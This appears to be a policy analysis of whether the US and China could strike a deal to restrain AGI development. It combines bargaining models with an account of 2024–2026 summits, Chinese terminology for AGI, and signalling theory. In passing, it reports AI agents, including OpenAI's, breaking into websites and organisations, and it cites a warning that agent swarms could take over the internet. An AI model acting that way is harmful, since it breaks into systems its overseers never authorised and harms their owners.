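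A right to catch up would best answer the complaint that a deal would freeze the doubtful state in second place. That state would keep a research team and a modest cluster at work, and could train up to its rival's level if the deal ended. If this preserved half of its chance of winning, it would expect to lose 1 by stopping, while the convinced state would gain 10. At a price of 5.5, halfway between, the doubtful state would lose 4.5 if its doubt proved wrong. But the convinced state would be paying a rival that stayed ready to race, and its inspectors would have more permitted activity to distinguish from cheating. An American official who wanted to preserve the lead, which Trump said in September was his aim, would see little reason to pay for that.

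## How Washington and Beijing responded to calls for restraint, 2024–2026

Neither government has publicly made the other an offer like the ones in these models. The closest thing to a test came between November 2024 and November 2026, when American presidents met Xi five times and the head of a leading American AI company called for a worldwide slowdown. Neither government publicly offered to limit frontier training or automated AI research in those two years, but they agreed on several smaller things, which they often described differently.

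### From Lima to Beijing

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a late-2026 Czech news report on volny.centrum.cz. They stated a shared position but set up no way to verify it. The agreement covered military uses of AI and did not limit the models companies could train. A government can want people to control its nuclear weapons whatever it expects of AGI, so the two presidents could agree on this even if their expectations differed.

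Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and made a trade deal. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on it lists Chinese commitments to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, effectively drop export controls on rare earths and end retaliation against American chipmakers. None of these limits AI development. But Beijing agreed to give up leverage over minerals as part of a wider truce, so it will trade concessions on one issue for gains on another when the exchange suits it.

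AI came up during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters, in answer to a question, that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He gave no topics or date in the remarks reported by Xinhua, China's state news agency. According to Fudan University (2026), the visit helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would lead to.

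In July, Reuters reported that the governments were planning these talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was getting ahead, and they pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. Other Chinese critics say that leading countries propose limits in order to stay in front. Anyone who accepts both explanations has little reason to see an American proposal as sincere, whether the United States is leading or losing its lead.

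### Amodei's essay and the two answers to it

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". But according to the Associated Press, he thought that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of the best AI chips and the machines that make them.

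The essay came out during a dispute that involved his own company. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, including Anthropic's Claude. Distilling means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use the method and that the United States wanted a monopoly.

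China responded officially to the essay twice within two days. On Sunday an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". On Monday Guo said at the foreign ministry that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern it.

Guo's reply was vaguer than the editorial. He objected to the tone and the motive but did not rule out slowing down, which he could have done if Beijing had wanted to. He also didn't say what China would do if someone proposed the same limit for both countries. China's state security minister had recently called for faster work on setting up a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The official position seems to have been that the danger is real and the American plan hostile, which leaves room for a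 different plan without promising to accept one.

The same weekend, Trump played down the calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that the United States was ahead of China. He had already dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*.

In the earlier model of a mutual halt, a leader who expects a large prize, thinks he is winning and laughs at the danger would be the hardest to bring to an agreement. A convinced state that gives itself an 80% chance of winning and sees no risk of catastrophe values the race at 0.5 × (80 − 20) = 30. Its doubtful rival, if it saw no such risk either, would give up at most 3 to end the race. Trump was talking about AI in general, however, so he may not fit the role of the convinced state.

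### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also," and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). At the White House, Xi wanted competition kept "within bounds" and spoke of a shared responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development'* quotes both leaders.

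Only Trump reported that China wanted to leave AI where it was, though his account may be true. Beijing could have told him this and still been open to an offer, because a state that doubts AGI has little reason to propose limits, even if it would accept them in exchange for something it wanted.

Xi's remark about development comes closer to addressing automated AI research than anything else in the two governments' public exchanges. Taken literally, it would forbid AI systems from designing their successors unless people directed the work. But "human control" could also mean something much weaker, such as a company's managers being able to switch the system off. Xi did not say which he meant. In the Chinese account of the November meeting, he asked only that AI itself stay under human control.

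At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* both report these agreements. However, the White House called the dialogue the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and stated that the leaders had agreed to use the term SI rather than AI. Xinhua reported no agreement on terminology and was still using "artificial intelligence" after the leaders met in November.

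On 28 November, Trump scolded a television journalist for saying "artificial intelligence" and wrote that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*, 2026). This could complicate the drafting of a restraint agreement. The treaty text by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent superintelligence in the older sense, but an official who read the word as Trump uses it might think they wanted to ban AI altogether.

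Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits training. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The incident channel is still worth examining, because running one would require each government to find out what happens inside its own companies.

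Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would need technical staff to handle the reports. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done that summer. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents during AI research, so her version would also cover some of those accidents.

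Such reports give a government part of what it would need to enforce a limit, since it can't police training runs it doesn't know about. But a company files a report after an accident and can then carry on. Governments may also keep the most useful details to themselves. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the US National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubted that US-China relations would allow much more than this. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A rival that believes it can catch up will rate its chance of winning higher, and in the model it then demands more in return for a halt.

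### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In his speech to the summit, Trump opposed "globalist regulation" but also said that SI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful in managing those bad elements" (Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). He was acknowledging some danger rather than calling it a hoax, but he did not say how anyone should manage it.

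The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on something new. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, as Reuters reported. The first version would cover a drone picking out a single truck, but the second might not. The Czech report raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

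The Chinese account does not mention it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control. It also reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The United States had published no account of the talks by 20 November (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

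Bessent and Xinhua might be describing the same exchange. If Xi said that AI must stay under human control and Trump agreed, an American official could fairly conclude that this included armies. Beijing might also have agreed to something specific and preferred not to publish it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, so a published rule about human involvement would work against that aim. Either way, the Lima understanding of 2024 was narrower, and it was clearer because launching a nuclear weapon is a well-defined act.

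Bessent said that the rivalry over technology would not affect the understanding, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

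Americans outside the administration were asking for much more. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the risk of losing control of superintelligence, in the older sense of the word. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027. Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. Beijing could then hear calls from Washington for both restraint and stricter chip controls, as it did from Amodei.

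Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their remaining business is mainly tariffs, including a truce that runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### How good a test this was

Beijing has rejected one plan for slowing AI, which came from a businessman who could not offer anything on Washington's behalf and would have kept the chip controls in place. Its reply therefore doesn't show how it would respond to an equal cap on both countries, or to a cap in exchange for chips. People who cite the reply as proof that China will never accept limits go well beyond the evidence, as do people who take Xi's remarks about human control as a sign of unspoken willingness.

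Trump's refusals are better evidence, because he has the authority to negotiate and he rejected "anything to control or stifle SI", which would include a deal between two countries. They give some support to the view that Washington is harder to persuade than Beijing. But nobody has publicly asked Xi to accept a limit, and he might have answered as Trump did if someone had. Leaders who hope to get concessions in return for stopping also have a reason to sound unwilling. Either government could have made a private offer that a published summit summary would be unlikely to mention.

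The agreements the two governments reached don't help much in choosing between the rival views, because almost any two nuclear powers would agree to keep people in charge of launching warheads, to talk, and to warn each other about accidents. A state that doubted AGI was coming would agree because it gave up little, and a state that feared AGI would agree because these measures were better than nothing. The change between Busan and Washington is a little more informative. In October 2025 trade dominated the deal. Eleven months later, after AI agents had broken into real organisations that summer, the governments were arranging to report AI accidents to each other. This fits the idea that alarming events lead governments to negotiate, although the two governments had agreed to the talks in principle in May, before the worst of those events.

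Neither government has tried, at least in public, to trade chips or tariffs for a limit on AI training. Linking the two would not be hard, because the same officials handle both. Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks and also handles trade with China, and China's commerce ministry confirmed in September that its senior trade negotiators had held the first AI talks with the Americans. So far the negotiators have kept the subjects apart, and Washington has tightened chip rules while asking for cooperation on safety.

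In September the two governments issued separate accounts and disagreed about what to call the technology, and in November they left the main result to be announced in a television interview. They can accept this for a hotline or a general principle, but a compute threshold would require them to put the same number in the same text and mean the same thing by it.

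## Whether US and Chinese expectations about AGI are converging

The case for an early deal relies on the claims that Washington expects AGI while Beijing does not, and that Beijing is changing its mind. The evidence for both is mostly plans, speeches, interviews and essays, written for very different readers. An order from the State Council, China's cabinet, to its ministries is fairly good evidence of what the leadership expects, because officials have to act on it. A founder's promise to investors is weaker evidence, and a foreign ministry spokesman's answer to a reporter is weaker still. No public text can rule out that a government is concealing what it thinks.

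### What 通用人工智能 means

Foreign analysts disagree partly because they translate the same term differently. Chinese writers use 通用人工智能 for "artificial general intelligence", but it can equally mean "general-purpose AI", a system, such as a chatbot, that does many jobs. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* gives both translations and a third, "general artificial intelligence", and treats the right choice as dependent on context.

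In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for the development of 通用人工智能. China's top leaders had never used the term before, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. In early 2025 the newsletter published an imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China was racing to AGI. The sceptic relied heavily on how party newspapers, which usually explain important new phrases, covered the term after the meeting. A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily cited the meeting and contrasted 通用人工智能 with specialised AI, using the term to mean systems that can do several tasks. GovAI found a more ambitious definition in another state newspaper, Economic Daily, which described 通用人工智能 as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability".

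Officials seem to have used the less ambitious meaning. The industry ministry included the term, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, in a funding round for projects that aimed to build data centres of 1,024 graphics processors by 2025. American companies were building clusters of 100,000. In April 2025 a state research institute, CCID (2025), surveyed the 通用人工智能 "industry" and used the market for large language models to show its growth. Since nobody has built AGI, the analysts must have meant products already on sale. Western translations have also been inconsistent. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "General Purpose AI" for a term that the centre's researchers elsewhere translate as AGI.

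The term "AGI" has not become steadily more common in the most authoritative texts. Kyle Chan (2026) found in *Does China care about AGI?*, from his newsletter High Capacity, that Beijing rarely uses it.

| Date | Text | Does 通用人工智能 appear? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council plan for AI | In passing |
| April 2023 | Politburo statement | Yes |
| April 2025 | Xi's remarks to a Politburo session on AI | No |
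| August 2025 | State Council's "AI Plus" opinions | No |
| March 2026 | Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 | In one clause |

### What Beijing asks its officials to do

The best evidence of Beijing's priorities is AI Plus, a campaign to spread AI through the economy and government. The State Council's opinions on the campaign call for new AI devices, agents and similar products to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. None of the targets for 2027, 2030 or 2035 concerns how capable China's best model should be. The campaign covers more than factories and shops. Its first priority is science, where the State Council wants large scientific models and faster discoveries.

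The Politburo study session of April 2025 is harder to interpret. At these sessions a scholar lectures the country's leaders, and the state media publish what Xi says about the subject. Chan notes that Xi called AI a "strategic technology" that would lead a new industrial transformation but did not mention AGI. Zilan Qian's 2026 ChinaTalk essay, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, identifies the scholar as Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who thinks of AGI as a machine that can cope with physical surroundings and people as well as process data. China's leaders have therefore probably heard about AGI from someone who takes it seriously, though Qian reports Zheng's general views and not what he told the Politburo.

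*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, makes the strongest case that Beijing already wants AGI. It argues that Beijing's policy combines wide use of AI, which brings growth and public support, with frontier research, which lets China reach AGI under its own control. Xi's statements show that he cares about more than applications. In 2018 he urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI, and in April 2025 he asked for advances in basic theory and for AI hardware and software that China controls.

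They don't show that Xi expects machines to match people, though. Jamestown acknowledges that he did not use the term in 2018 and infers that his plans presupposed it. By that reasoning, any support for basic research would prove a belief in AGI, and nothing Beijing published could count as evidence of doubt. Some of Jamestown's other examples fit the more modest meaning better. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan for 通用大模型, or "general-purpose large models", which Jamestown takes as a sign that AGI had entered industrial policy. In December 2023 more than 120 companies entered a competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of 通用人工智能, so the organisers must have thought it already existed.

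Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Jamestown in the same year. Besides describing what Chinese advisers expect, they write in The Wire China that it is unclear whether China's top leaders even see AGI, as Americans usually define it, as a desirable goal. Not wanting AGI would be a separate reason not to race, and a breakthrough in California would not necessarily remove it.

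### One clause in the Five-Year Plan

Both articles appeared before the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which is now the best official evidence of a change. The plan's section on models and algorithms encourages work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, robots and swarms of cooperating systems. It then adds "探索通用人工智能发展路径". *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, translates this as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The next sentence of the plan calls for general-purpose large models and industry-specific models to advance together.

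Qian concludes from this that Beijing now uses 通用人工智能 to mean AGI. In Qian's argument, readers could safely take the term as general-purpose AI in 2017, but the 2026 drafters listed general-purpose large models separately, so the older term must now refer to something else. The Chinese text supports the first half of the argument, since the two terms appear in separate sentences and officials are to explore one and promote the other.

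The second half is less certain. In Qian's translation, China explores pathways "toward the development of" AGI, but the original Chinese text has no word for "toward", and officials can explore a development path for something they already have. A system that understood video, used software and controlled a robot would be more general than today's large models and still be much worse than people at most cognitive work. The four technologies the drafters list just before the phrase would suit such a system. The drafters probably meant something more ambitious than a chatbot, but they may not have meant what OpenAI means by AGI.

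If Qian is right that the two terms differ, Jamestown's evidence is also weaker, because the ministry's 2025 instruction concerned general-purpose large models. The plan's wording also has a local precedent in measures that the city of Beijing published in 2023 for "探索通用人工智能新路径" (exploring new paths for 通用人工智能) through robots and brain-inspired systems. National drafters may have adopted a phrase that municipal officials had been using for three years.

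Trivium calls the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The State Council used the same characters in 2017, so this is true only if their meaning has changed since then. Trivium reads "exploring" as a hedge by leaders who aren't convinced that ever-larger models are the only route. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, calls the reference notable but adds that much of the section on AI repeats the AI Plus document almost word for word. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant complained that the supposedly greatest invention in history had received less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

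Chinese readers have mostly focused on the rest of the chapter. In August 2026 the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) described the core of the policy as taking applications as the guide. In June, Lu (2026) repeated in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". Lu Chuanying is a well-connected scholar in Shanghai writing for foreign readers, and his claim is hard to reconcile with the plan. But the latest Chinese document he cites dates from January, so he may have written before the plan appeared.

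Another clause in the same chapter may matter more. The drafters ask officials to assess the case for building extremely large AI computing clusters ("论证建设超大规模智算集群"). ChinaTalk's sceptic argued in 2025 that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but had spread them among small clusters, many of them underused. The sceptic took this as a sign that nobody in China believed in AGI enough to gather the chips in one place. If the assessments lead to construction, Beijing will have committed money to frontier training, whether or not it calls the result AGI.

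### What Chinese scientists and companies expect

The Chinese government also funds research whose stated aim is AGI. CSET agrees with American commentators who admire how widely China applies AI, but argues that the country's state-sponsored pursuit of AGI has continued alongside this. China backs large language models, brain-inspired designs, brain–computer interfaces and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Many of its scientists see no conflict between applying AI and pursuing AGI, because they think systems will become general by being used on real problems. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a city-wide attempt to do both.

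Any count of Chinese institutions devoted to AGI would have to include the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The city and national ministries backed its foundation in 2020. According to its brochure, it set up a national laboratory for 通用人工智能 (AGI) with Peking University in 2023, and the education ministry supports its training programme. Yet CSET reports that BIGAI has chosen not to pursue very large language models, and its director, Zhu Song-Chun, says that it has already built an AGI agent. In remarks collected in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* (2026), he describes the agent, Tong Tong, as a simulated little girl who began by stacking toys in a virtual room and now does chores and deals with neighbours in a virtual town. He thinks most people at companies who talk about AGI use the word to raise money.

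Zhu is defending a rival programme, but he is right that Chinese founders are speaking to investors and recruits when they talk about AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who was also selling cloud computing, said in 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Alibaba had promised about $52 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, while Amazon alone spent $78 billion in 2024.

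Other prominent people disagree. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, has said that the strongest AI is far from AGI and once predicted that AGI would not arrive before 2034, according to Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026). Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thinks China should concentrate on practical development problems. Both companies also have products to sell, and they may find AGI awkward to discuss if their customers want results this year.

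Qian identifies a more interesting difference, in how people think AGI will come about. Leaders of American laboratories increasingly expect that AI will build its own successor by writing software and doing research. Many Chinese scientists and founders prefer a path in which a model learns from text and images, predicts how the world responds to actions, controls a robot, and uses the results to improve itself. Andrew Yao, who won computing's Turing Award, considers embodied AI crucial for machines to understand the physical world. Wu argues that self-improvement cannot succeed on fixed data, because such data contain only what people have already expressed. A cycle of improvement that requires robots to work in places like workshops and kitchens would take much longer than one that runs entirely inside a data centre.

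Chinese developers are meanwhile doing much of what American ones do. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published work on a system that feeds records of its own tool use back into its training. The institute claimed that the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the start-up MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither described this as a step towards recursive self-improvement. Both figures come from the developers, and faster coding is useful even to a company with no interest in AGI. But Qian argues convincingly that analysts who search Chinese texts for Silicon Valley's vocabulary will miss automated AI research that goes by other names.

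People and ideas also move between the two countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist came from OpenAI and wants to build AGI, which the story reposted by Awesome Capital in June 2026 presents as a sign of a shift. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* reports that leaders of several laboratories spoke at AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu held in January. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* finds that users of a popular online guide learn mostly from Silicon Valley sources. The first person based in China on the guide's list of AI leaders is Robin Li, in ninth place. So Chinese engineers know what Americans mean by AGI, and some have adopted the idea, but few of them advise the Politburo.

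### Washington holds several views

Foreigners would find it just as hard to say what the United States expects. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect major advances soon. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might do most of what software engineers do within six to twelve months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, aims to have AI in 2028 that can build its successor unaided. Both companies are raising enormous sums on the strength of such forecasts, and Zhu objected to AGI talk in general for this reason. However, some of their employees have asked for a slowdown, which suggests that the forecasts are not just a way to attract investors.

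The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The commission can only make recommendations, and members of Congress hold a range of views. Some repeat its warnings about China, while Ansari wants a pause.

The White House has changed its view more than Beijing has. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that the Biden administration built its chip controls partly to secure a lead in AGI. They describe the Trump administration as more sceptical about AGI, which fits the remarks by Krishnan and Sacks. Trump's officials still speak of a winner-take-all race, but they are referring to AI in general.

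Analysts in China can read too much into American documents, as Jamestown does with Chinese ones. Lu thinks American governments have been laying the groundwork for AGI since 2016, and he counts the Trump administration's 2025 orders as part of that effort. But as he describes them, the orders concern data centres, exports, "woke AI" and the use of frontier models in energy, materials and medical research, and a government that doubted AGI could have signed all of them.

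Trump's renaming of AI as "super intelligence" is weak evidence of US expectations about AGI, since the new name covers technology that already exists. A government that seriously expected machines far more capable than people would probably want to keep a separate word for them. Officials who say "super intelligence" while opposing limits may expect only better versions of today's products.

After the Washington summit, Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. When a reporter asked about the term two days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson answered that China "respects" the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). In the Chinese transcript, the reporter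 used 超级智能, which is also the Chinese word for superintelligence in the older sense, but the spokesperson used only 人工智能, the ordinary word for AI. This tactful answer reveals almost nothing about what Chinese leaders expect, though it does show that they avoided endorsing a word that might have committed them to a view.

The widest gap in expectations therefore seems to lie between the leading American laboratories and both governments, with Chinese companies at various points in between. Officials in Washington and Beijing have lately wanted fairly similar things from AI: wide use at home, adoption abroad, and no dependence on the rival. The views of DeepSeek's founder are closer to Altman's than to those of the officials who run AI Plus. The division between laboratories and government is less clear in China, where the state funds institutes that pursue AGI and where, as Qian observes,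 state-backed laboratories justify such research by citing AI Plus. American companies have far more influence over their government's expectations for the future than Chinese companies have over theirs.

### Four beliefs, four answers

US and Chinese companies have converged most on the belief that AGI is likely and near. More Chinese laboratories name AGI as their goal than in 2023, and even Chinese investors have become less sceptical. Zhu Xiaohu, a venture capitalist, called believers in AGI "delusional" but said in early 2025 that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe". But US and Chinese timetables still differ by years. Lu told an audience in Shanghai in May 2026 that AGI forecasts are generally too optimistic (Lu 2026, *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition*), although he also thinks the two countries' paths may converge. The gap between the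 governments has narrowed since 2024, mainly because the White House became more doubtful about AGI. Beijing has moved slightly the other way, with a single clause about exploring it.

Neither government has clearly said that AGI would be decisive, though both say this of AI. In 2018 Xi called AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global competition, and in 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the advantage. The two governments therefore had no large gap to close on the importance of AI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the AI conference in Shanghai that July, mentions reports that Beijing was considering restrictions on exports of its most advanced models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no pressure to stop publishing them. A ban on such exports would suggest that Beijing had begun to see the models themselves as strategic, which would be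 new.

The two governments differ most openly over AI's dangers and, contrary to the usual picture, Beijing sounds more worried than Washington. The Five-Year Plan calls for managing AI's risks throughout its life cycle, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and Xi repeatedly stresses human control. The gap widened when Trump replaced Biden, who had agreed with Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It may have narrowed a little in November 2026, when Trump acknowledged "some bad elements". Concordia AI notes that the plan says more about general institutions than about specific risks. Jamestown adds that keeping AI "controllable" also serves the Party's internal security, so the word can mean stopping chatbots from discussing forbidden subjects as well as stopping AI from escaping human control.

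Chinese and American writers mostly agree about who leads now. China Electronics News acknowledges that China is still chasing in some technologies and is short of computing power. They disagree about whether the lead will last, and their answers depend partly on their theories of AGI. Qian suspects that each country imagines a kind of AGI that favors its existing strengths. The United States has chips and expects a breakthrough in software, while China has factories and expects one that needs robots. If AGI does need robots, American dominance in chips would matter less and Chinese scientists would have longer to catch up. So if Beijing became convinced that AGI was near, it might also become more confident of getting there first and ask for more before agreeing to stop.

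## Whether a state's professed doubt can be believed

Suppose the woman with the old desk notices the dealer running his hand along the drawers. She says her uncle loved it and she could hardly bear to part with it. He says it is a nice copy. Neither learns anything from the other's remark, because each would have said the same whatever they privately thought.

If two governments can reach a deal on AGI because they hold different beliefs about it, the terms depend on those beliefs, so each government has a reason to misstate its own. Whether it gains by exaggerating or hiding its doubts depends on what it wants.

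| Speaker | Impression it wants to give | What it gains | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of one-sided restraint | AGI may be near, and we might win | A higher payment | More talk of AGI once a buyer appears, especially abroad |
| Trailing state that privately wants a mutual halt | AGI hardly concerns us | Payment for something it wants anyway | Indifference in the talks, urgency in plans at home |
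| State that means to race | AGI hardly concerns us | A rival that relaxes | Public silence while chips and engineers gather in a few places |
| Buyer of restraint | AGI matters only a little, and you are far behind | A lower price | Officials who belittle the rival's chances while offering concessions |

The second row follows from the earlier model of a mutual halt, in which a doubtful state wanted a payment to accept, while a convinced state that expected to lose the race would have signed without one. Such a state could therefore collect a payment by pretending to be doubtful. Professed doubt deserves more suspicion in talks about an equal cap than in talks about one-sided restraint, where it lowers the payment the speaker can demand.

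Beijing has sounded less enthusiastic about AGI than China's leading companies, whereas a state seeking large concessions in return for limiting AI would have reason to play up its prospects. That is some evidence of real doubt, but sounding doubtful would also suit a state that meant to race. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the sceptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer calls this diplomatic rhetoric meant to avoid alarming the Americans. Geopolitechs thinks China's official reticence leads foreigners to guess at its plans, including a secret Manhattan Project. These guesses are hard to check because, as Kreps and colleagues point out, outsiders can count missiles but can't easily see datasets, code or private computing clusters.

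### Why asking does not settle it

Fearon argues that private information alone can't explain why rational governments fail to reach a deal, because both would gain by sharing what they know and settling. They withhold information because each also wants good terms for itself.

In one model, a state decides how much to take from another without knowing how hard the other would fight. The second state can first announce anything it likes without penalty. Unless the first state picks its demands at random, it will demand the same amount whatever it hears. If some announcement led to a smaller demand, the second state would make it no matter how hard it would fight, so the first state would learn nothing from it.

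On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He was telling the truth, but German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say this even if it was bluffing. Three days earlier, their secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The sender reports only a range within which the truth lies, and the message tells the receiver more when the two want similar things. Rival states want opposite things when they bargain over how much each must give up to limit AI, so a stated probability of AGI would convey next to nothing. They want roughly the same thing when it comes to runaway AI agents, so a hotline message calling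 an accident serious could be believable even if the sender withheld the details. This may partly explain why Washington and Beijing agreed to a channel for incidents while neither has told the other, at least in public, how likely it thinks AGI is.

### An offer that is sometimes too low

The basic model can show the losses this can cause. Suppose the convinced state, which values its rival's restraint at 20, doesn't know which of two kinds of rival it faces. A doubtful rival puts the chance of a decisive prize at 0.05 and loses 2 by stopping. A half-convinced rival puts it at 0.25 and loses 0.25 × 0.2 × 200 = 10 by stopping. The convinced state makes one offer, which the rival can accept or reject.

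An offer of 10 succeeds with either kind of rival and leaves the buyer a gain of 10. An offer of 2 leaves it a gain of 18, but only a doubtful rival accepts. The low offer is therefore better on average if the buyer thinks the chance of facing a doubtful rival is above about 56%. If it puts that chance at 70%, it expects an average gain of 12.6 from offering 2. If that estimate is right, the rival refuses three times in ten, and the two states miss a deal that would have given them a combined gain of 10.

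The buyer's gamble was sensible, even though it failed. An American official who reads many careful papers showing that China doubts AGI will be more inclined to make an offer that a half-convinced Beijing would turn down. Planning to raise the offer after a refusal does not help much, because a doubtful rival who expected a better offer would refuse the first one too.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general no procedure can avoid the loss. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object, and whose possible valuations overlap, so neither can be sure that a mutually beneficial trade exists. If both are free to walk away and no outsider contributes money, no set of rules will produce a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

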